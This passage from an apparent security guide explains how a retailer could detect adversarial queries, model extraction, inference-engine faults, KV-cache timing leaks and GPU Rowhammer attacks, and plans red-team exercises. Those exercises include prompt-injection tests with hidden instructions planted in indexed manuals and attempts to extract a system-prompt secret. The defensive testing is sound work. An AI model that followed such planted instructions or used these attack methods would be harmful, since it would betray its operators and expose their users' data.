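4. It sorts the hashes as numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Blacklight fingerprints each query image by rounding its pixel values, hashing every window of 20 consecutive values with a secret salt, and keeping 50 of the hashes. It flags the query if more than 25 of those 50 match the fingerprint of an earlier image. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and 3,053 windows. Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 windows, so more than 99% of the hashes stay the same. An attacker without the salt can't work out which 50 hashes Blacklight will keep.

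Li and colleagues also calculated how often two images would match by accident. If an image has N hashes, of which D differ from those of the other image, and the fingerprint keeps S hashes and needs more than T matches, then

P(match) ≤ Σ_{k>T} C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 80% of the hashes different, the chance of a match is below one in a million.

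In tests on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within two to seven queries, although it needed up to 48 on average for one slow attack. Fewer than 0.1% of harmless images set off an alert. When Blacklight also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) later showed that attackers who adapted to the detector could raise their success rate against Blacklight and three similar defences from near zero to almost 100%. Immediately rejecting a suspicious claim gives such an attacker useful feedback, so the retailer could instead hold the claim for staff and send the same message it sends for any delayed claim.

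Harmless images can also resemble one another. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attacks with ordinary pictures and stills from fixed cameras. On larger images, an average of 42% of the queries that Blacklight flagged were harmless, mostly camera stills. The retailer could have the same problem when customers photograph goods against a plain white background, because rounding makes many windows identical.

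Lee and colleagues add a second check, based on how the model's scores change over time. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so the scores tend to drift in one direction, while those of unrelated photographs go up and down at random. When at least 15 similar queries have accumulated, their detector applies the Ljung–Box test:

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores and rₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. If the test looks only at neighbouring scores in a series of 15, a correlation of 0.8 gives a Q of about 11.7, which would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 cases. A correlation of 0.1 gives a Q of about 0.2, which could easily occur by chance. The detector flags the series if a Q that large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

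With this check, the average share of flagged queries that were harmless fell from 42% to 6%, and the detector still found essentially all attack queries. It took longer than Blacklight, averaging 45 queries on larger images. In the main test, Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills, which would remove any natural pattern over time, but they also tested 100 series of successive stills and had no false alarms. They report that the detector withstood the adaptive attack from 2023, though a newer attack might be designed to avoid the time pattern.

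A customer who keeps retaking a photograph until the damage is clear could produce the same pattern as an attacker. Few genuine customers will send 15 versions, so the minimum length protects most of them from false alarms.

None of these detectors helps if the attacker prepares the photograph on a substitute model and sends only the finished version. Attackers can build that substitute through model extraction, so detecting extraction also makes adversarial photographs harder to prepare.

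### Memory per account or across all accounts

A query-history detector can compare each photograph with earlier ones from the same account or from all accounts. An early detector by Chen and colleagues kept a separate memory for each account and banned the account after a match. It compared each query with its 50 nearest neighbours, so it needed about 50 similar queries to raise an alert. An attacker who needs 1,000 queries could spread them over a few dozen accounts and stay below 50 on each. To prevent this, Blacklight keeps one memory for all accounts.

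| | Memory per account | Memory across all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack from one account | Detected after enough similar queries | Detected after enough similar queries |
| Attack spread over many accounts | Missed if each account sends only a few | Detected until the memory is erased |
| Search | Only the customer's own history | Every recent photograph |
| Likely false matches | A customer's repeated uploads | Also different customers' pictures of the same product |
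| Privacy | Ties each fingerprint to a person | Can work without names, but compares everyone's photographs |
| Suitable response | Limit or review the account | Hold the claim, since the account alone may look harmless |

Both cases need little storage. Li and colleagues estimate that a million fingerprints take up 2 GB, so the retailer would need about 1 GB a day. Comparing full images would be far slower than comparing fingerprints. On one server, it took 23 minutes to compare one image with a million others, whereas Blacklight could search 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds.

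Kubernetes may run several copies of the classifier and send a customer's photographs to different pods, so a pod that checks only the photographs it has received would miss most of the near-duplicates. The retailer needs a database shared by all the copies, and has to decide whether to accept or hold claims when that database is down.

Li and colleagues suggest erasing the stored fingerprints and changing the salt about once a day. An attacker could wait for each reset, but by their calculation the fastest attack would then take about three years. Nobody can simply turn a fingerprint back into a photograph, but someone who stole the fingerprints and the salt could check whether a known photograph matched one of them. Frequent deletion limits this risk.

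One memory for all accounts is the better choice for the retailer. It could store a coded account name beside each fingerprint, so that staff can look up related claims only after an alert. It may also reveal when two customers attach the same picture to different claims, which could be more useful than detecting adversarial photographs.

### Telling a copier from a heavy user

Someone extracting a model wants varied queries that cover as much of the model's behaviour as possible, and doesn't need near-duplicates. A detector therefore has to compare the overall pattern of queries with normal use.

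*PRADA* (2018) was an early test of this kind for image classifiers. For each new query from an account, it measures the distance to the most similar earlier query that the model put in the same class. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for natural photographs but often don't for artificial queries. PRADA raises an alert when a statistical test finds the distances too far from a bell curve.

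An attacker can restore the curve by adding useless queries, but this takes many of them. In one test on traffic signs, an attacker making 6,680 queries needed another 41,160 to avoid detection, about six useless queries for every useful one. A more serious problem is that many attackers now use natural images from another source. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA misses these attacks because it looks for the mixture of real and synthetic images that earlier methods produced.

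PRADA also works poorly on language models. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested the original PRADA on text. It flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, so an alarm did not help identify attackers. Detectors that judged questions one at a time did little better, and one did no better than guessing.

Liu and colleagues propose a test that examines 1,500 queries at once. A small model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places questions with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the new questions, X, with a sample of past harmless ones, Y, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

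MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

The function k is close to 1 for similar questions and close to 0 for very different ones. If X and Y come from the same mixture of topics, questions are about as similar across groups as within them, and the result is near zero. If many new questions are on a topic customers rarely ask about, the first term grows and the last shrinks. Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing harmless groups with each other, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

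The tests covered 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, with attackers sending between 5% and 100% of the queries. The table compares the method with PRADA, adapted to the same groups of 1,500 queries, and with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries are from the average harmless one.

| Detector | Harmless groups flagged | Detected at 5% attack traffic | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
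|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

If the retailer's chat model receives 500,000 requests a day, the requests form about 333 groups, and a false-alarm rate of 0.3% produces roughly one false alarm a day. Someone who sends 50,000 questions in a day makes up 10% of the chat traffic and would almost certainly set off many alarms. If they spread the questions over a month, they would make up only about 0.3% of the traffic, well below any share tested. Smaller groups wouldn't solve this, because with 100 questions per group the detector found only 1.2% of attacks that made up 5% of traffic.

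An alarm doesn't identify the attacker, so staff would have to use the request log to regroup the queries by account, then test each of the accounts with more queries separately.

The main difficulty is distinguishing heavy legitimate use from an attack. A supplier might ask 2,000 questions to check how the chat model describes its products, and the retailer's own staff might test every manual after an update. Both would send many systematic questions on a narrow subject, as an attacker would. The test by Liu and colleagues doesn't measure this problem, because each harmless group came from the same source as the questions used for comparison. The false-positive rate of 0.3% may therefore understate the rate for a service with new customers and changing products. The retailer can reduce false alarms by registering planned bulk use in advance and giving it a separate account.

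The sample of harmless questions must also be free of attack traffic. When 1% of the sample came from an attacker, detection of groups with 5% attack traffic fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% of the sample did, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless groups and only 0.3% of groups with 5% attack traffic, because the attack had become part of what it treated as normal. A retailer that updates its sample automatically from last month's traffic could train the detector to accept a slow attacker. A fixed sample from verified customers, with reviewed updates, would avoid this.

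Attackers can also choose questions that look more normal. In one experiment, this lowered detection at 5% of traffic from 84% to 70%, but also lowered the copied model's accuracy from about 76% to 67%. Liu and colleagues tested only two such variants on one task, and stronger variants may keep more accuracy.

These tests cover only one kind of extraction. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes copying a model's functionality from extracting its training data or prompt. The gateway's checks on answers are better suited to detecting leaked data and prompts than to detecting copying.

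### Extraction across thousands of accounts

The clearest public account of large-scale extraction comes from the developer Anthropic, which alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is also a common, legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models.

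| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic says gave the campaign away |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

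Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the report to argue for chip export controls. It doesn't publish the underlying records, a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so outsiders can't check how many campaigns it missed or how many genuine customers it suspected.

In the extraction attacks Anthropic describes, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily exceed. One proxy service, which resells access to models, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic's example of a harmless-looking prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

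Most of the signals in the table come from account and payment records, which cloud-native security tools don't normally read. The retailer has similar information in its shop system, including payment cards, delivery addresses and account creation times. It could count chat questions by shared card or address as well as by account. Families and offices may share these details, so a match should trigger a review, not an automatic ban.

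### What rate limits buy

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given period. If an attacker needs q queries, controls a accounts and can send r queries a day from each, the extraction takes

q / (a × r) days

With a limit of 100 questions a day per account, an attacker needs 500 days to ask 50,000 questions from one account but one day from 500 accounts. The limit therefore slows an attacker only if new accounts are hard to get. If each account costs $20 in verified phone numbers and purchases, 500 accounts cost $10,000, which may be more than a copy of the retailer's chat model is worth. That amount would hardly deter a company that wants to copy a leading commercial model.

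Limits work better for photographs, because a claim requires a purchase. If the retailer accepts three photographs per purchased item, an attack that needs 1,000 attempts requires 334 purchases. Very few honest customers would notice this limit. For chat, the retailer could choose a limit that 99.9% of accounts never reach and let the rest apply for a higher one.

The retailer should also return as little information as possible. A customer needs to know whether the claim was approved, not that the classifier was 87% confident. Li and colleagues tested two versions of an attack on small colour images. The version that used scores took a median of 1,961 queries, and the version that used only labels took 6,447. But a different label-only attack needed 957, so hiding the scores isn't enough. Adding noise to the scores protects even less against copying because, as *D-ADD* points out, an attacker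 can ignore the scores and keep only the top answer.

### What current serving software includes

The model-serving platform KServe can connect to Alibi Detect, Seldon's Python library. KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with Alibi Outlier/Drift Detector* describes two detectors. The outlier detector flags single inputs that don't fit the distribution of the training data. The drift detector reports when incoming requests as a whole differ from a reference set. KServe copies each request to a log, and Knative, which runs services in response to events, passes the copy to the detectors.

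Because the detectors work on copies, an alert may appear after the model has answered. The delay matters less for refunds than for chat, since the retailer can wait a few minutes before releasing the money.

KServe's example doesn't include a detector for adversarial inputs, although Seldon's *Alibi Detect* library lists adversarial detection as one of its three purposes. Seldon's serving platform, Seldon Core, can send logged requests to such a detector, and Seldon's MLServer can run Alibi Detect models directly. The library also includes a drift detector based on MMD, the measure that Liu and colleagues use to detect extraction. The retailer could therefore build a similar test by giving this detector embeddings of chat questions. A new product range or a holiday sale would also count as drift, so staff would need to investigate an alarm before treating it as an attack.

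| Detector | Main use | Available for Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | Unusual single inputs | Yes, through KServe or Seldon's software |
| Adversarial detector | Altered photographs | Yes, through Seldon's software; KServe's example would need changes |
| Drift detector | Changes in traffic, possibly including extraction | Yes, through KServe or Seldon's software |
| Blacklight and similar detectors | Repeated near-duplicates | As research methods that a team must integrate |
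| Test by Liu and colleagues | Extraction from chat models | As published research code, or partly through a drift detector |

Some of the integration is old. Seldon's *Outliner Detection*, a guide for Seldon Core, specifies version 0.9.0 of the library and Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in June 2023. Following the guide as written would put outdated software next to the model, and an image scanner might well flag it. The newer MLServer route may avoid that problem.

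Alibi Detect is also not open source in the usual sense. Seldon calls it "source-available", and Seldon's *MLOps shouldn't stop at deployment* says production use requires a licence. It is unclear from the documentation how actively Seldon still maintains the library. Before adopting it, the retailer should check the latest release date on PyPI's *alibi-detect* page, confirm that the library runs on a supported version of Python, and ask Seldon how long it will provide security fixes.

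## Covering the inference engine and the GPU

All of these detectors evaluate requests by the model's inputs and outputs. Requests from different users can also affect one another inside the inference engine, and most security tools barely monitor the GPU beneath the engine.

### What two customers share

Kubernetes can keep two pods apart, but two customers of the retailer's chat model send their questions to the same pod and the same process. The engine may put their questions in the same batch, and it keeps intermediate results in GPU memory. For every token it reads, a language model calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it consults for each later token. The engine stores them in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The space needed per token is

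2 × layers × heads × width × bytes per number

where heads are the parallel parts of each layer that store keys and values, and width is how many numbers each part stores. For a typical model with 8 billion parameters (32 layers, 8 heads, a width of 128 and 2 bytes per number), this comes to about 131 KB per token, or 262 MB for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. If two prompts begin with the same text, such as the retailer's standing instructions, the engine can calculate that part once and use it for both.

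Network policies and runtime rules don't separate requests handled by the same process. Only the inference engine's own bookkeeping keeps one customer's data out of another's answer, and a mistake there can do harm even if it doesn't let anyone run code.

### Testing an engine with overlapping requests

Ordinary tests send one request and check the reply, so they miss faults that appear only when requests overlap. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, describe a tool from the University of Maryland called GRIEF that looks for such faults. It is a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied inputs to find ones that cause failures. Each input is a timetable of events from several clients, and GRIEF works in four steps:

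1. It starts with a timetable that specifies when each client sends a request, cancels it, disconnects or waits. Some requests share the beginning of their prompts, so the engine will reuse its cache.
2. It changes the timing, adds or removes events, or joins parts of two timetables. For example, it can fill the cache with one and then apply heavy load with the other.
3. It runs the timetable on a live server and records response times, errors, resource use and changes in the cache. It keeps the timetables that put the server under most strain and alters them further.
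4. It repeats suspicious runs under controlled conditions to rule out chance.

The last step has to allow for rounding, because tiny numerical differences can change a model's choice between two almost equally likely tokens. GRIEF finds the first token at which the original answer y and the repeated answer y′ differ, and calculates

Δ = L(y′) − L(y)

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the repeated run gave to each token. If the original token was among the likeliest candidates and Δ is small, GRIEF dismisses the difference. Probabilities of 50.1% and 49.8% give a Δ of 0.006, which rounding could explain. Probabilities of 99% and 0.01% give 9.2, which suggests a fault.

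Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a small model. Their paper, from May 2026, counts 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers had confirmed 10 and two had CVE numbers. By July the count was 16, with 10 confirmed and four CVE numbers, according to Brachfeld (2026), who reported on the work for the university. The paper's own breakdown covers 13:

| Failure | Found in vLLM | Found in SGLang | Confirmed | What a customer would notice |
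|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state | 5 | 2 | 7 | A fluent answer that may be wrong |
| Slowdown or stall | 2 | 2 | 2 | A very long wait, or no answer |
| Crash | 1 | 1 | 1 | An outage |

The stall is the best documented. Eight ordinary clients shared a vLLM server and normally waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. A single attacker then sent one kind of valid request repeatedly for 47 minutes, one at a time. During that period, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no errors, and response times returned to normal once the attacker stopped.

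Existing tools can detect this. The researchers used eBPF to find the cause. The operating system kept pausing the engine's main loop, which left the GPU idle while requests waited. An alert on long queues combined with low GPU use would distinguish this from ordinary heavy traffic, which keeps the GPU busy. The retailer's coverage map was based on the assumption that slow requests come from the attacker, but here most of them come from the victims. Staff would have to look for the account whose requests kept completing while everyone else waited.

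The crash occurred when SGLang served several adapters, which are small add-ons that specialise one model for different tasks. GRIEF found it in about two minutes, and replaying the 53 events crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) appears to describe the same fault. It rates the severity at only 3.7 out of 10 and listed no fix in mid-August. *SGLang Project (sgl-project) SGLang 0.5.10.post1 Reachable Assertion* (Zyz3366, 2026) reports that the server then stays unresponsive until someone restarts it. Kubernetes can restart it automatically if the operator has set up a health check that detects the failure.

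Both attacks need a client that can choose its own request settings. The retailer's customers only type into a chat window, and the front end builds the request, so they can't choose an adapter or an unusual setting. The gateway should still refuse any setting the front end doesn't use, because an intruder in another pod might try to contact the engine directly.

### Whether one customer's text can reach another

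Leaked text would be the most serious failure, but the evidence for it is mixed. Brachfeld writes that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. The original report of the main vLLM fault, *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* (Zyz3366, 2026), explains how this could happen. vLLM reuses blocks of cache memory without erasing them, so a new request might read what an earlier one left there.

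Zhao and colleagues gave a model school arithmetic problems alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggers the fault, ten times each. One problem was to work out how many baby outfits a woman has. The model gave the correct answer, 87, when the problem ran alone, but answered 63 in all ten runs with the trigger because it left out the first 24. The wrong answers stayed the same when the researchers replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text, so they concluded that the fault doesn't behave like a direct leak of text.

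Even the fault itself is disputed. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, has marked the record as disputed since August, and OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still carried that label at the end of October. A third party quoted in the record argues that vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and that different groupings cause harmless rounding differences. That would explain why the trigger's text made no difference, since only the grouping would matter. However, answers stayed correct alongside a normal request, and GRIEF is designed to dismiss near-ties. A good test would be to repeat the experiment with VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1, a vLLM setting meant to make answers independent of the grouping, because wrong answers that persisted would point to stale memory.

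The retailer can't settle this with an image scanner. According to the record, versions up to 0.19.0 are affected and the proposed patch didn't fix the issue. A scanner that relies on version numbers may therefore stop reporting the fault after an upgrade even if the behaviour remains.

Either way, a customer who gets a wrong answer will probably blame the model. The answers in the experiment were fluent and usually well formatted, and the server logged no error, so they looked like hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce on their own. If the chat model recommends a bulb that is too powerful for a lamp, staff should send the recorded prompt, alone, to a test copy with the same weights. If the copy keeps recommending the wrong bulb, the cause is the model or a document it read. If 50 attempts all give the right bulb, staff can be 95% confident that the model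 gets this prompt wrong less than about 6% of the time. One bad answer could still be the model's own mistake, but several bad answers that never recur when their prompts are run alone suggest a fault in the engine.

Leaked text is easier to recognise. A staff account can regularly send questions that contain a unique, made-up order number, and the gateway can raise an alert if that number appears in anybody else's answer. False alarms should be extremely rare, but the check is slow. If 500 of the day's 500,000 chat requests contained such a number, a fault that leaked 100 random requests a day would leak one of these numbers about every ten days.

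### What response times reveal

A cache can leak information even when it works correctly, because a prompt whose beginning is already in the cache gets a faster answer. An attacker guesses what someone else wrote, sends the guess and measures the wait for the first token. A short wait means someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Mirage* (2026) cites attacks that recover prompts this way by trying one possible continuation after another. It also assumes an attacker may time the rest of the answer.

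*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports measurements of the leak on production hardware. When two users' prompts shared their first 2,119 tokens, the cached request took 22% as long as an uncached one. With 1,447 shared tokens, it took 37%. The difference is easy to measure at these lengths but shrinks as the shared text gets shorter. It also depends on model size, load and hardware, according to *CacheSolidarity* (2026).

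The retailer's prompts start with standing instructions, followed by retrieved passages and then the question. An attacker who guesses correctly mostly learns that another customer recently asked about the same lamp, which does little harm. The leak is more serious when a member of staff pastes in a long complaint or contract, because anyone with a copy of the document could find out that the retailer is working on it. Later messages in a conversation also reuse the cache, but only the customer's own part of it, so they reveal nothing to others.

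Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers. vLLM can do this by mixing a secret salt into the cache's index, so that only requests with the same salt share entries. *Governing the KV Cache* points out that putting a customer identifier at the start of the prompt has nearly the same effect. The drawback is that each customer's first message can't reuse cached instructions that are shared across customers.

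Suppose a conversation has five messages and, with a shared cache, the wait for the first token after each message is the measured 22% of the uncached time. With separate caches, the first message takes the full time, so the average wait rises to 37.6% of the uncached time, an increase of about 70%. Separate caches also use more memory. If 100 customers are chatting at once and each cache holds its own copy of 2,000 tokens of instructions, the copies take up about 26 GB.

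*CacheSolidarity* is one of several proposals for selective sharing, in which requests share harmless text and keep sensitive text separate. Until its engine includes such a system, the retailer could run one copy of the engine for staff and another for customers. This protects the more sensitive prompts from outsiders and keeps the shared instructions in the cache for each group. It also limits how far a fault like the ones GRIEF found could spread, but it requires a second GPU or a larger share of one.

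Anyone testing for this leak should make sure the "uncached" request is new. *Governing the KV Cache* warns that if the cache has already stored it, both requests will be fast and the test will seem to show no leak. Some engines can also report how many tokens came from the cache, which would let an attacker learn whether text was cached without measuring response times. The gateway should remove that figure from replies.

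### What monitoring can see of a GPU

A runtime detection tool can't use calls to the GPU driver to work out what the GPU is calculating. Alex Zenla, the founder of the security company Edera, says in LinuxInsider that products which advertise bypassing the processor and operating system also bypass firewalls, network policies and eBPF. Edera sells an alternative, and the article gives no measurements, but the argument is sound because eBPF programs run inside the kernel, which these products bypass.

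GPUs record metrics such as utilization, memory use and memory errors. NVIDIA's DCGM exporter publishes these metrics for Prometheus, and they can reveal work that is missing from the engine's logs. If the logs account for 14 hours of GPU time in a day and the GPU was busy for 20, something else used the other six. It could be a cryptocurrency miner or a retraining job that someone forgot to record.

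Reading counters every few seconds should add little overhead. Tools that trace each GPU operation produce much more detail and may slow the engine noticeably. A buyer should replay an hour of recorded traffic at full load, with and without the tool, and compare answers per second and the slowest 1% of response times.

### Memory left behind by another program

To attack the GPU itself, an attacker must be able to run a program on it. The retailer's customers can't do that, but an intruder in a pod, a malicious package in the retraining job, or another company sharing the machine could. Existing tools may therefore catch attackers before they reach the GPU.

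*LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that one program could read data that another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast area for intermediate results. An attacker could use this leak to read somebody else's conversation with a language model. The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and container boundaries didn't stop it. Earlier academic work had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs.

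The researchers' test for the flaw is simple enough for the retailer to use. One program repeatedly fills local memory with a known value, while a second reads local memory without writing to it first. If the second program ever finds the value, the GPU leaks. Fixes for such flaws usually come in driver or firmware updates, so it makes sense to run the test on every type of node and repeat it after each driver change.

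### Changing a model one bit at a time

Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows. In an attack called Rowhammer, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip their bits. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs, using cards with GDDR6 memory. The attack reduced the accuracy of models by up to 80%.

A single flipped bit can do so much damage because of how computers store a weight. A common 16-bit format stores it as

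±2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

where e is a five-bit exponent and m holds the finer detail. If the highest bit of e flips from 0 to 1, e increases by 16 and the weight becomes 65,536 times larger. A weight of 0.01 turns into about 655, which can swamp everything else the layer calculates.

The change exists only in GPU memory, so the file on disk still matches its signature, and a rule that watches for writes to the model folder does not trigger. Restarting the engine reloads the correct weights but also erases the evidence. The retailer could instead run 100 reference photographs through the classifier every ten minutes and compare the scores with recorded ones. That would catch severe damage quickly but might miss a flip that affected only one product.

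The usual defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. ECC was enough against the early attacks, because they flipped very few bits. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to hammer the important rows far more often and compared the results on the same model of card, an RTX A6000:

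| Attack | Bits flipped per GB, ECC off | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | No |

With so many flips, some fall in the same block. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues estimate that such an attack would make a cloud machine unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. Three flips in one block can escape ECC, and the researchers used one such case to gain full control of the host machine.

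That takeover took about four days of intensive memory access on the card to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. No customer requested that GPU time, so comparing GPU use with the engine's logs may well reveal the preparation. The card's error counters also help, but Lin and colleagues warn that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that a triple flip doesn't trigger the repair mechanism operators would normally watch.

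GPUThor worked on four GPU models (RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), all of them workstation cards that some cloud providers also rent out. In the researchers' tests, it didn't flip any bits on newer GDDR6 cards or on cards with HBM, the memory in most large data-centre GPUs. The type of card is therefore the first thing to check, although these results don't prove that the cards without bit flips are safe.

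There is no complete fix for the affected cards. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, NVIDIA advised in August switching on ECC and the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. NVIDIA also recommended monitoring errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. A driver update alone won't fully solve the problem. OSG reports that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit a takeover of the host, but Lin and colleagues' attack with a triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on. Users may not always be able to follow the advice, since the cloud provider that rented Lin and colleagues three of their four cards offered no way to switch on ECC.

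### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor runs the program in a virtual machine whose memory the host can't read, and a supported GPU joins the protected area through an encrypted connection. Before the owner releases the model's decryption key, the hardware provides a signed record of what software is running, a step called attestation. If the retailer rented machines from a provider it didn't fully trust, confidential computing would make it much harder for the provider's staff, or an intruder on the host, to copy the weights or read conversations.

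The same barrier blocks the retailer's own monitoring. A protected virtual machine has its own kernel, so Falco or Tetragon on the host would detect only that the machine is running and exchanging encrypted data. Probes that read prompts from the host would stop working. Detailed GPU counters may also be unavailable, because they could reveal something about the data. Edera gives every workload its own kernel, which similarly limits tools that run only on the host.

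The retailer can recover much of this by running the monitoring inside the protected machine and sending the records out through an approved, encrypted channel. The security team should include the detection tool in the attested software, or an intruder on the host could start the machine without the tool. Investigators will also find it harder to copy a compromised machine's memory, so the logs need to be good enough to investigate the attack without a memory copy.

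Confidential computing does not stop attacks that arrive as ordinary requests, and customers inside the protected machine still share batches and a cache. Lin and colleagues also cite research that found data leaks in the connection between the processor and the GPU. For the retailer, which runs fairly ordinary models, the added protection probably doesn't justify losing visibility into the engine, but a hospital that processes patient records on rented machines might reasonably decide that it does.

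### What to require on a shared cluster

The first five requirements apply to any shared inference engine. The rest matter most where several teams or companies can run their own programs on the same GPUs. The retailer could meet most of these remaining requirements by giving each production model a whole GPU.

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Separate engine copies for staff and customers | Send made-up order numbers from a staff account; none should appear in customers' answers |
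| Separate caches for private text | Send a long new prompt from one account, then from another; the second should not be faster |
| No request settings that the front end doesn't need | Send the gateway a request with an extra setting; it should refuse |
| An alert when requests wait while the GPU is idle | Pause a test engine under load and time the alert |
| A health check that requests a short answer | Make a test engine unresponsive; Kubernetes should restart it |
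| No untrusted programs on a production GPU | List every pod that can use each GPU, including notebooks and retraining jobs |
| No readable leftovers in GPU memory | Run the two-program test on each type of node |
| ECC and the IOMMU switched on, with alerts on memory errors and unexpected resets | Query every node, and ask the cloud provider where the setting isn't visible |
| GPU time that matches the engine's logs | Run a harmless GPU program that isn't in the logs; it should raise an alert |
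| Unchanged weights in GPU memory | Compare scores on reference inputs every few minutes, allowing for rounding |

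## Testing the coverage and responding to alerts

Each control the retailer has added can fail without anyone noticing. A rule may look for a field that an update has renamed, or an alert may go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The retailer can find such failures by running a harmless version of each attack.

### Keeping the tests safe

The security team first needs written permission from whoever owns the models, the cluster and any rented machines. It should run most exercises on a test copy with the same tools and rules as the live system, using accounts that can't receive a real refund. One person should be able to stop a test at any time.

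Test photographs also have to stay out of the monthly retraining, or the exercise becomes a real poisoning attack. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends tracking which user inputs end up in training data, and those records would let the retailer exclude its test uploads. The Coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open.

### One exercise for each row of the map

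The pass marks below are suggestions for the retailer. A company with more at stake should set stricter ones.

| Attack | Exercise | Telemetry expected | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in through the inference engine | Submit an outdated engine image to the pipeline; in a test pod, make the server process start a shell, a Python script and a download | Scanner finding; process and connection records | The pipeline refuses the image, and a person answers an alert for all three actions within 15 minutes |
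| Copying the weights file | Copy a dummy file of the same size from the model folder to the retailer's own server, by five methods | File reads by an unfamiliar program; a large outgoing transfer | An alert for all five |
| Adversarial photograph | Send 300 altered photographs, each from a different original, to a test classifier | Detector scores and held claims | No more than 20 accepted without review |
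| Poisoning through uploads | Add 250 mislabelled photographs from test accounts to a copy of the training set | Origin records; screening results | Given the account names, staff remove all 250 and retrain within a day |
| Backdoor planted through uploads | Train a test model with a patch as the trigger, then send it 100 claims that show the patch | Disagreements with the small trusted classifier | At least 96 go to a person |
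| Model extraction | Add five scripted campaigns of 50,000 questions to replays of recorded chat traffic | Counts per account; alarms from the extraction detector | An alarm on the same day for all five |
| Recovery of training data | Fine-tune a test model on 20 invented customer records, then try to extract them | Prompts, answers and the gateway's findings | The model reveals at least one record, and the gateway stops every one |
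| Direct prompt injection | Send 300 different attacks that ask for a harmless secret in the system prompt | Prompts, answers and screening results | The secret gets out no more than 20 times |
| Indirect prompt injection | Offer 100 test manuals for indexing, each with a different hidden instruction to add a nonsense word to answers | Screening results; document identifiers and hashes | At least 96 stopped; staff trace a nonsense answer to its manual within 10 minutes |
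| Inputs that waste computation | Send long-running requests to a test engine under normal load | Time and tokens for each request | An alert within a minute, and no longer wait for other users |

A control that flagged everything would pass most of these tests, so the team should also send harmless requests by the same route. If 3,000 ordinary photographs trigger no alerts, the false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%.

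Based on the coverage map, the standard runtime rules should not raise any alerts during the photograph tests. If one does, the testers may have done something a customer couldn't, such as copying the photographs into storage with a script.

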